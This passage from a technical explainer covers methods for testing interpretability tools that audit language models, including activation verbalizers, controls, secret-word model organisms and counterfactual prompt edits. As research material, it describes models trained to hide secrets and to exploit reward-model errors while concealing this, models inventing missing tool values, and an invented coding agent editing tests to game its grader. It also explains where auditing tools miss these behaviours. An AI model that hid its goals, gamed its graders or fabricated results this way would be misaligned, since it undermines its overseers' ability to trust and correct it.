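- the age group of a blogger (901 posts, three groups)
- the period in which an author wrote a book, between 1700 and 1920 (996 excerpts, three periods)
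- the native language of someone writing an essay in English (849 essays, nine languages)

The test excluded documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B answered questions either from the document or from only NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random points in the document, with eight explanations per point. Each question had 32 wordings, so that the result wouldn't depend on an unlucky phrase. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations than with the document under almost every wording.

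A verbalizer that only recovers the text should not produce this result, because the same model read the complete text in the other condition. The simplest interpretation is that Qwen3-8B detects signs of an author's background as it reads, and that the explanations convey them better than Qwen3-8B can when asked.

There are two other possible interpretations. First, the NLA's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, which may have taught the verbalizer to comment on period and style. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write the same summaries from the text might do just as well without activations. Second, the explanations gave Qwen3-8B dozens of separate notes to consider before it answered. A fairer comparison would have Qwen3-8B first write as many notes of its own about the text. I expect these changes to narrow the gap, though not necessarily to close it.

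Bazzani and Mossing also gave the documents to Claude Opus 4.8. From the text alone, it was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, though its advantage was smaller for bloggers' ages. The information was therefore in the text, but Qwen3-8B could not report it.

Whether this counts against the NLA depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who only wants to know an essay writer's native language would do better to ask Opus 4.8. But a correct answer from Opus 4.8 doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B had picked up on the language, and the explanations are some evidence that it had. This evidence is stronger because the verbalizer was built from Qwen3-8B, which is poor at working out the language from text. A verbalizer built from Opus 4.8 could easily infer the language from a rough idea of the essay, so the test would be much less informative for the most capable models. Bazzani and Mossing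 advise choosing new attributes that the audited model can't reliably state.

Accuracy on the historical period rose during the first 100 training iterations and later declined, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information that does little for reconstruction with details that help more.

### Information is not yet reasoning

If the explanations of an essay do draw on a representation of the writer's native language, an auditor can conclude that the activations contained this information, but not that Qwen3-8B used it to choose a word, let alone that the model had any view about the writer. Bazzani and Mossing note that activation tools, including NLAs, have so far not improved on the transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

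In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar point about models that report on their own states. Earlier researchers had shown that a model could learn, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels computed from its own activations. One set of labels indicated whether the model was relying on a fact it remembered or on a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the embeddings of two names, such as France and Rome. It predicted the labels with 50% accuracy, compared with 46% for Llama-3-70B, so predicting them as well as the model did not require access to its internal states.

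They add that even a test requiring such access would not be sufficient. A sentiment classifier reads a model's hidden states, but nobody thinks this means the model is reflecting on its own sentiments. Similarly, an explanation can correctly report that an activation represents a grader but be wrong that the model was trying to please one.

### A checklist of controls

Each control should rule out one rival explanation for the tool's answer. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), which tried to move activations from one model to another, used two such controls. Passing a model's own activations through the same code changed nothing, which showed that the code was sound. Inserting random vectors of the right length reduced accuracy to zero, so an arbitrary vector would not work.

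For the coding agent in the earlier invented example, whose explanation claims that the model thinks the exit code is what gets graded, an auditor could run four controls:

- **Text only.** Give the transcript up to the same token to a copy of the target and to a stronger model, and ask each what the agent is probably thinking. Sample as many answers as there are explanations. If the readers mention grading as often as the explanations do, the claim may be a guess from the prompt.
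- **Shuffled or foreign activations.** Explain activations from other coding sessions and count how often a grader appears. For an oracle, keep the question the same and swap in the other activations. The best comparison uses the same text in a different model, as in the secret-word test from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, where explanations named another model's word at no more than 2.8% of positions in the shared text. The judge needs this control as well. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) took a judge that looks for one trained-in quirk and applied it to descriptions of models with other quirks, to measure how often it finds the quirk by accident.
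- **A verbalizer with different knowledge.** Fine-tune a copy of the target on facts that contradict what the verbalizer would assume, for example that a certain company grades code by its comments. Then score the answers twice, once against what the target learned and once against the ordinary assumption. This takes more work, but an auditor only has to do it once for each tool.
- **A neutral question.** Ask an oracle "What is the model considering?" before asking whether it is thinking about a grader. Then try several wordings, including one that suggests the opposite. An NLA receives no question, but the person or model that reads its explanations does, and a reader who is looking for a grader is more likely to find one.

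## Scoring the tool on models whose hidden facts are known

Controls can show that a tool's answer did not come from the prompt, but an auditor also needs to know how often the tool is right about a model's internal state. Measuring this requires a model whose internal state somebody already knows. Researchers therefore train a particular fact or habit into a model on purpose and call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. A typical test has four steps:

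1. Fine-tune a copy of a model until it acts on a fact without stating it.
2. Run the copy on prompts that don't contain the fact, and save its activations.
3. Have the verbalizer explain the activations, and count how many explanations name the fact.
4. Do the same with a model that lacks the fact, to see how often explanations name it by accident.

If the fact appears often in step 3 but rarely in step 4, the verbalizer must have got it from the activations. A miss is harder to interpret, because the verbalizer may have failed to read the fact, or the fact may be in the model's weights but not in that activation.

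### Models that keep a secret word

The most widely used model organisms are the secret-word models mentioned earlier, which play a version of Taboo. The secret word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints. Karvonen and colleagues tested twenty such copies of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own word. They took activations from prompts that tried to get the model to reveal its word, then asked their activation oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another model, which secretly followed instructions encoded in its prompt, the oracle's lead was smaller (59% to 52%).

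Groups score this test differently, so their recovery rates can't be compared directly. Bazzani and Mossing ran 100 prompts on each of twenty Qwen3-8B models, showed Claude Opus 4.8 one explanation at a time and let it guess three words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports how often an explanation states the word outright.

Recovery also depends on which token positions the auditor reads. Bazzani and Mossing found the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* trained a simple ranker to choose positions from the layout of the chat, such as whose turn a token belongs to. It counted a reading as successful if it found at least one relevant explanation. Reading only the ranker's top 5% of positions gave 95.8% of the success rate of reading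 every position, compared with 59.4% for a random 5%.

The tool's success also depends on the layer it reads. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLA on layer 24, but for six of the words it did better with activations from earlier layers. A version that reads 28 layers at once recovered these six words more often. Results also improved during most of the 500 training iterations. None of these changes affects the information in the target model, so failing to find a secret at one layer and one token is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

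### Explaining the difference between two models

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can subtract its activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues run the same text through both models and give the verbalizer the difference at each token:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Most of what the two models represent about the prompt should cancel, leaving what fine-tuning changed. The verbalizer had only learned to explain whole activations, so the group first checked that it could handle sums and differences, using word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the best position, 80% to 87% of explanations named the expected word ("queen" in this case), and almost none named the subtracted word.

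On the secret-word models, explanations of the difference recovered most of the words, even from neutral prompts. The most informative positions were before the user's message, where activations can't depend on what the user asks. An auditor could therefore find the word without having the fine-tuned model generate any text. The assistant's turn was the least informative part, although it worked best for Bazzani and Mossing's ordinary activations.

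As a control, the group counted how often each model's explanations named the other models' words. "Book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in explanations for all the models, so a high recovery rate for either word is weak evidence that the tool read it from the model's activations.

The researchers then trained the verbalizer further, with a bonus for naming the secret word on six of the models, and tested it on seven models with other secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen explanations also became less likely to use words that suggest concealment, such as "hint" or "secret", by an average of 9 percentage points. This is a drawback because an auditor may care more about whether a model is hiding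 something than about which word it hides.

Broader traits were harder to recover. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An agent read the explanations and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, and a grader scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues, who used the same rubric, explain that a score of 2 means the agent identified the subject area.

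| What the agent could use | Mean grade |
|---|---|
| Patchscopes, logit lens and steering, applied to the difference | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Conversation with both models, no activations | 1.80 |

The NLA's explanations usually opened with a label for the genre, such as a blog-style article with financial advice. The agent treated this label as the main finding, and its hypotheses rarely mentioned that the advice was harmful.

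### Concepts added by steering

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways its trainers didn't intend. Steering gives more control because the researcher chooses exactly what to add to the activations. Bazzani and Mossing's steering test, mentioned earlier, covered 58 concepts. They built a vector for each concept from 64 pairs of contrasting passages, then added it at every token while Qwen3-8B read ordinary web pages:

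h′ = h + α · m · v

Here v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, m is the median length of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A judge decided whether each explanation of the resulting activations was noticeably about the concept.

The NLA named concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, even though it was trained on layer 24. Its performance improved through most of training, as it did for secret words.

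This is a clean test of whether explanations respond to the activation, since the web pages have nothing to do with the concept. But it is an easy test, because with α at 1 the added vector is as long as a typical activation, while a thought that arises naturally may take up a much smaller part of the activation. The researchers also chose layer 12 because steering worked best there, and dropped the concept of xylophones because its vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones. An injected concept isn't a step in any reasoning, so success on this test doesn't show whether a verbalizer can explain why a model did something.

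### Invented records

Researchers can sometimes know the right answer without altering the model. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks in which Qwen3-8B had to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status. A tool it needed was broken, so the information was unavailable. They kept the cases in which the model reliably made up the missing value over 24 attempts and didn't admit it.

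For each case, they averaged the activations around the invented value and sampled 48 explanations. Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for signs that the information was made up, such as the phrase "mock license records". A score of 7 or more counted as a detection.

On transcripts with no fabrication, the false-positive rate was about 1% per explanation. If errors were independent, an auditor who samples 48 explanations per passage would see at least one false alarm in about 38% of passages with no fabrication (1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38). Comparing the share of flagged explanations with 1% is therefore safer than acting on a single flag.

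A bigger problem is that the results varied greatly between NLAs that differed only in their random training seed. Bazzani and Mossing therefore did not use the test to compare NLA designs. An auditor usually has only one NLA and can't tell whether it is good at detecting fabrication. If its explanations don't mention fabrication, that is only weak evidence that the model was honest.

They did use the test to study averaging. Signs of fabrication are spread over the whole invented passage, so detection improved as they averaged over more tokens, until the window became longer than the passage. Any averaging made secret words harder to recover, because information about the word is concentrated at one token and averaging dilutes it.

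The test also has a weakness that the secret-word models don't share, because a careful reader could work out from the transcript that the model had invented the value. The transcript shows that the tool failed and that the model reported a value anyway. A verbalizer that inferred the fabrication from traces of the broken tool would score as well as one that read the model's own recognition of the falsehood. The model may also have lost track of the failure, in which case an explanation that didn't mention fabrication would be correct.

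### The audit of a model that exploits its graders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a task closer to a real audit. Their target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier project, trained to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

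The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the earlier project. Depending on the experiment, it could talk to the target, read NLA explanations, inspect the components found by a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To succeed, the agent's report had to establish that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

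Anthropic reports that agents without access to training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, used the NLA to explain activations across the answer, and found an explanation that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because those agents often found the fictional study almost immediately. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

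At a 13% success rate, twenty independent runs of the agent would include at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.87²⁰), but in a real audit nobody would know which reports were right. To learn how often agents reach such a conclusion by mistake, researchers would also need to run them on an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

The grading also made the task easier than a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an older rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, so an agent could succeed by finding an explanation that labelled a habit as a reward-model bias. This was reasonable because the researchers already knew the label was true, but in a real audit, the auditors would have to treat the explanation as a lead and confirm it.

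The result depended on the layer. The NLA in the audit read activations from just before the middle of the model, where researchers had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of a new model wouldn't have this earlier research to help them choose a layer.

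The source of the NLA's information is also unclear. Its training corpus contained none of the invented documents, but the researchers had initialized it from the audited model, which had already been trained on them. The verbalizer's own weights may therefore have stored information about the Oxford study. Given an activation about a chocolate recipe, it could have mentioned the study even if the target's activation didn't represent it. The secret-word tests avoid this problem because their verbalizers came from the original models, which had never been trained on the secrets.

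The layer results are some evidence against this explanation. If the NLAs at the later layer also started from the audited model, they had the same information about the study, but their explanations didn't mention reward models. This fits the earlier research, which found no reward-model feature at later layers. A more direct test would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe and see whether the explanations still mentioned reward models.

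The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover what a model has learned, because the audited model contains the information either way. But it matters a great deal for the claim that the target was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate.

### Arithmetic without written steps

Naming a word or a bias is simpler than describing a line of reasoning. In June 2026, two researchers tested whether explanations could describe the steps of a calculation. They gave Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions and made them answer immediately, so any working had to happen inside the network. The researchers then used the released NLAs to explain the activation at the last token before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation five times, and the researchers took the median grade.

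Most of the problems were too hard to solve this way, and Gemma and Llama got only 15% and 18% right. On the 123 easiest, each model answered 45 correctly and 78 incorrectly:

| What the explanation contains | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
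| At least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The explanations for Qwen2.5 were much worse. The grades for reasoning are also less certain than those for answers. Grader agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 on whether an explanation predicted the answer, 0.73 on the method and 0.59 on intermediate values.

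A verbalizer that guessed would produce the same gap between right and wrong answers. If it recovered the problem, it could easily invent steps towards the correct answer, but it would struggle to invent the particular mistake behind a wrong one. A verbalizer that read the models' reasoning could also produce the gap if the models guessed on problems they couldn't solve.

Two further experiments made it hard to rule out that the explanations were guesses. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation explanations from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten imitations reconstructed the activations as well as the real explanation did. In the second, the researchers changed only the price of a can in a problem about buying soup. For all three NLAs, the reconstructed activations were further from the real ones than the average activation across the different prices was. Gemma's NLA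 did capture some of the differences between prices, but errors this large give little reason to trust the intermediate numbers in an explanation.

An auditor most wants to know why a model went wrong. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two came with an explanation that identified the mistake with reasonable confidence. One of the two problems asked for the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, which is 6. Gemma answered 561, and the explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561.

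This success is less striking than it looks, because Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without seeing the explanation. The researchers also corrected the answer by editing the mistake out of the explanation and steering Gemma with the change. But in a wider test on 65 problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, compared with 10 for an edit from a random other problem. In many cases, merely disturbing the activation seems to have been enough.

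Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar but much larger test, with 4,913 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Qwen3-8B again had to answer immediately, and the NLA explained the activation at the final token before the answer. But their judge checked only whether an explanation mentioned a technique, such as Vieta's formula, that was plausible given the problem and the answer, not whether Qwen3-8B had used it.

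In one example from the June test, Gemma was asked how many diagonals an octagon has. It answered 20, and the explanation gave the formula n(n − 3)/2. Gemma may have used the formula, since 8 × 5/2 = 20, or it may have memorised the answer and recalled the formula without using it. The researchers found that Gemma could evaluate the formula when given n = 8, but they considered this only weak evidence that Gemma had used it. They also found that the formula appeared in explanations one layer before the answer did.

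The MATH score is also generous because a problem passes if any of five explanations does. A guesser that named a plausible technique 20% of the time would pass 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of problems. The score is useful for comparing NLAs, but a high score would not show that explanations describe the model's actual method. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model to solve the same problems by different methods, then check whether the explanations named the right method for each copy.

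### From planted facts to natural ones

Planted facts may be easier to read than what a model learns in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, built on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent could use activation differences on seemingly unrelated text to identify what researchers had trained into them. The traces overpowered those of ordinary chat training, and the paper calls them "artificially strong" compared with what realistic training would leave.

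The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the intended trait. With this problem in mind, Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chats for 90% of the fine-tuning data for their secret-word models, so the 21% recovery rate is better evidence about natural cases than a rate from models trained without those chats would be. In the tests by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the secret was often readable before the user had written anything. A natural motive that arises only in certain situations would probably not be readable that early.

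Scores on different kinds of claim also change differently with training. As Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for longer, the NLAs kept getting better at recovering secret words and injected concepts, but their performance on MATH rose early and then declined. Scores on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused an answer barely changed after the first 100 iterations. So an auditor who chose the NLA that was best at finding secret words might get one that was worse at describing a calculation.

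Recovery rates are highest for claims about what an activation encodes. A secret word, for example, is a single concept, and a text search can confirm that an explanation contains it. No test here measures how often an explanation gives the right reason for an action when several reasons would fit the same transcript. The audit of the Haiku variant comes closest, but it scores the agent's final report rather than each claim about a motive.

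An auditor should therefore use the model organism that most resembles the claim being checked. For the coding agent in the earlier example, researchers could train one copy of the target to expect that a program grades the exit code and another to expect that a person reads the code. Both copies would process the same transcript, and a verbalizer built from the original model would explain their activations. Researchers could also train versions of each copy with increasing amounts of unrelated data, to measure how quickly recovery falls as the planted belief becomes fainter. If the explanations no longer included the right grader while the belief still changed the agent's behaviour, an auditor could not be reassured by explanations that don't mention a grader.

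## Testing a claim by changing the prompt

Auditors rarely have a model organism that matches the behaviour they want to explain, but they can often change the prompt and run the model again. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and an explanation attributes this to a hint in the prompt. If that is right, the model should give a different answer when the auditor removes the hint. The transcript alone can't show whether the hint led to the answer, because it contains both in either case.

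### From a claim to a prediction

The auditor should work in this order:

1. Write down which part of the prompt to change, which behaviour to count and how large a change to expect. Fix a yes-or-no question that decides whether a response shows the behaviour.
2. Change only that part of the prompt.
3. Sample several responses to the original and edited prompts, and compare how often the behaviour occurs.
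4. Repeat with a control edit of similar size that should make little difference if the claim is right.

The number of samples limits how small an effect the auditor can detect. If a behaviour occurs in half of all responses, the difference in its rate between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 percentage points (√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.13). A fall of 50 points would be nearly four standard errors, but a change of 15 points could easily be chance. With five responses per batch, the standard error is 32 points.

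Control edits matter because some behaviours are fragile. If almost any edit stops a behaviour, we learn nothing from seeing one particular edit stop it. In the toy case where a system prompt rewarded even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6's choice between odd and even also depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

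In the earlier invented example, the claim was that the coding agent thinks the exit code is what gets graded. An auditor could add the sentence "Nothing records the exit code of test runs" to the prompt and predict that the agent will edit the tests less often. As a control, the auditor could instead add "Nothing records how long test runs take." If the agent edited the tests in 18 of 30 runs with the original prompt, 5 with the first sentence added and 17 with the control, the results would indicate that the exit code matters to its behaviour.

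### A coding mistake with several possible causes

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case. A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which computes:

floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. One hypothesis was that the parameter names caused the error, since "max" is not the largest number the function can return.

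| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The first renaming confirms the prediction, and the others refine it. Either name alone causes few errors, but another pair of names that suggests limits causes many. Removing the surrounding code is a useful control because it changes far more text than the renaming but has almost no effect.

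The result of asking Gemma to look for bugs is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, which ran the investigation, used this request to test whether Gemma had noticed the bug but not mentioned it in order to be helpful. It recorded that idea as refuted because many errors remained, but the request halved the error rate. The request may have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, or Gemma may sometimes have noticed the bug without mentioning it. An auditor should record that the request had a partial effect and that the cause is unsettled.

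### Did the hint cause the wrong answer?

Bazzani and Mossing used the same kind of edit to test NLA explanations. They showed Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. Qwen answered the last question five times with the misleading square and five times without it.

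A case counted as influenced if Qwen chose the marked option when the square was present and answered correctly when it was absent. It counted as uninfluenced if Qwen gave the same wrong answer with and without the square. The researchers kept only questions on which at least four of the five answers agreed, which left 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 an explanation of the activation at the last square, together with 48 other explanations labelled as influenced or uninfluenced, and it estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. The score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen influenced case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen uninfluenced one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two influenced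 cases get 0.7 and 0.4 and two uninfluenced cases get 0.5 and 0.2, the influenced case is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The score rose sharply early in training, then barely changed. Changes that helped on most of the other tests, such as letting the verbalizer read many layers at once, also didn't raise it. So the explanations carry some signal about influence, but the usual improvements to training don't seem to strengthen it. The explanations may not even be describing influence, because the judge could learn from its labelled examples that certain words tend to accompany influenced cases.

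The transcript doesn't show what Qwen would have answered without the last square, although a good reader may be able to guess. So this test is harder than the similar one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which was only about a fact in the text.

### Comparing activation tools with the transcript

The randomNum case comes from a much larger set of experiments. Karvonen, who also led the work on activation oracles, and three colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find odd behaviours and test their causes:

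1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It also writes the yes-or-no question for counting each behaviour, which then stays fixed.
3. An agent built on Opus 4.6 forms hypotheses and tests them with roughly 10 to 15 prompt edits. Another model counts the behaviour in 30 new responses to each edited prompt.
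4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim is true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15. The researchers left out results in between. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent chose to test each of them. A model that isn't shown the outcome describes each edit, so the wording can't reveal it. The researchers also removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effect they couldn't reproduce.

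They then asked whether tools that read activations help to predict these outcomes. A predictor model received the transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It could not run the edit itself. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

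| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more or fewer tool calls, and on all 4,433 claims before filtering. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

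The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only three of the 479 true claims (0.6%) had an explanation that explicitly stated the causal link. Searching the explanations of every token in the transcript raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUROC by just 0.001.

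Sometimes an explanation misled the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video platform, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name. NLA explanations at that point described a list of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. But "xqc" was the default value of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default stopped Gemma from filling it in. The predictor had got this right when it was given only the transcript.

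More often, the predictor seems to have assumed that an edit had no effect because the NLA's explanations didn't mention one. When the NLA changed Opus 4.8's verdict, it was usually towards the edit having no effect. Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. An auditor could make the same mistake and conclude that a hint didn't matter because no explanation mentioned its effect.

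The researchers also checked whether earlier successes with NLAs had needed an NLA. They described four behaviours from the original NLA work, including the replies in Russian and the misreported tool result, to two older Claude models. Without revealing the causes, they asked for the five most likely explanations. For each behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. But if a model can list good hypotheses without a tool, the tool needs to help choose between them, and the CHIVE tests showed no sign that it did.

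### How far the result reaches

The CHIVE result is strong evidence against relying on these tools for causes that a prompt edit can isolate, but weaker evidence about cases where no clean edit exists. In a comment under the forum version of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls it a fair test. However, they had most hoped the tools would help with questions such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, where it can be very hard to write a realistic alternative prompt.

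The behaviours in CHIVE are also simpler than those in many audits. In the accompanying blog post, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than the reason for a coding mistake. They also point out that auditors often want to know what a model believed, not what it would have done otherwise. But these questions are hard to separate. For example, "The model viewed the bypass as legitimate" is reassuring mainly because it implies that the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions if it had thought this was wrong. Until the tools do better on checkable cases, the researchers would treat causal claims based on these tools only as "suggestive evidence".

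### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

CHIVE's results can also be used as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and a much larger Qwen model on about 40,000. Each example consisted of one of the model's own transcripts followed by a question about whether a given edit would change what the model had done.

On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved at judging whether a hint had changed an answer, though no training example targeted hints. Before training, when users stated their opinion about a moral dispute, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it said so in 82% of cases where this was true and 9% where it was false. The larger model still rarely reported being influenced and identified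 only 11% of the true cases.

These gains don't seem to come from the models inspecting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues used the same two models on a narrower task and found that each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. It is unclear why the results differ.

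Training the models to write out the causes in their own words worked less well. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations contained specific, confidently worded causes that were often wrong.

### Naming an influence without saying whether it mattered

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood separated three things an explanation might convey: which answer an influence favoured, which answer the model gave, and whether the influence had changed that answer. Sood used two of the smaller released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Most of the questions came from international opinion surveys, so they had no correct answer that might explain why the model changed its response.

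Sood put each question to the model twice, once unchanged and once with an influence added. The influence was a short biography of someone who preferred option C, a statement that most people had chosen C, or four other questions that all had the same answer letter. Sood counted the model as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. The NLA explained the activation at the end of the influenced prompt, and Sood trained a simple classifier to recover each of the three facts from the words in the explanation. Sood tested the classifier only on questions it hadn't seen in training.

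The classifier recovered the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It also did well on the direction of the influence (0.81 and 0.92 where there was enough data). But it could barely tell whether the model had been swayed, and knowing only the model's answer worked just as well:

| Influence | Explanation | Model's answer alone | Linear probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
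| Biography with a preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| What most people chose | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The probe's score of 0.859 suggests that the activation contained information that the explanation left out, but this information need not be about what the model would have answered without the influence. Since a swayed model always gives the suggested answer, a probe could do well by detecting whether the answer matches the suggestion. Suppose that in 100 trials the influence sways the model 20 times, the model already favoured the suggested option 25 times, and it gives some other answer 55 times. Detecting a match would then give an AUROC of (55 + 25/2)/80 ≈ 0.84 without any information about the model's original answer.

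The explanations usually conveyed both the suggestion and the answer, but a classifier that only adds up a weight for each word can't easily compare the two. A stricter test would keep only trials in which the model gave the suggested answer. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they tested their trained models on hints.

Sood also tried to find out why the explanations lacked this information. Adding a true sentence about whether the opinion had influenced the model helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one. Sood infers that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting this influence. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that reconstruction only weakly constrains claims about what a state does. But the reconstructor had probably been trained on few such sentences, so it may have been unable to use one even if the activation contained the relevant fact.

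The classifier detected swayed answers much better (0.83 to 0.92) on another set of questions, in which users stated an opinion before asking. That set has only 32 distinct claims, many of them similarly worded, so Sood considers it an easier test. The largest released NLAs might do better, but they did not fit on the available hardware.

### Do the tools miss the information, or is it absent?

If the activations contain information that the tools miss, better training could fix the tools. For example, researchers could reward a verbalizer for predicting the results of prompt edits, using data from CHIVE. Sood's probe is the best evidence that the activations contain such information, though the doubt about matching answers still applies.

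The other possibility is that one activation often doesn't contain the answer. An activation comes from a single run on a single prompt, and what the model would do with another prompt depends on its weights and on a computation it hasn't run. Bazzani and Mossing lean towards this explanation for their hint test, suggesting that activations may carry little information about alternative prompts and that NLAs may already report whatever information is there.

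The right explanation may depend on how the hint works. Suppose Qwen first arrives at C, then switches to B because of the square next to B. Its activations may then contain traces of both answers, and a good tool could report them. If the square instead makes Qwen choose B without working on the question, the activations may contain no trace of C.

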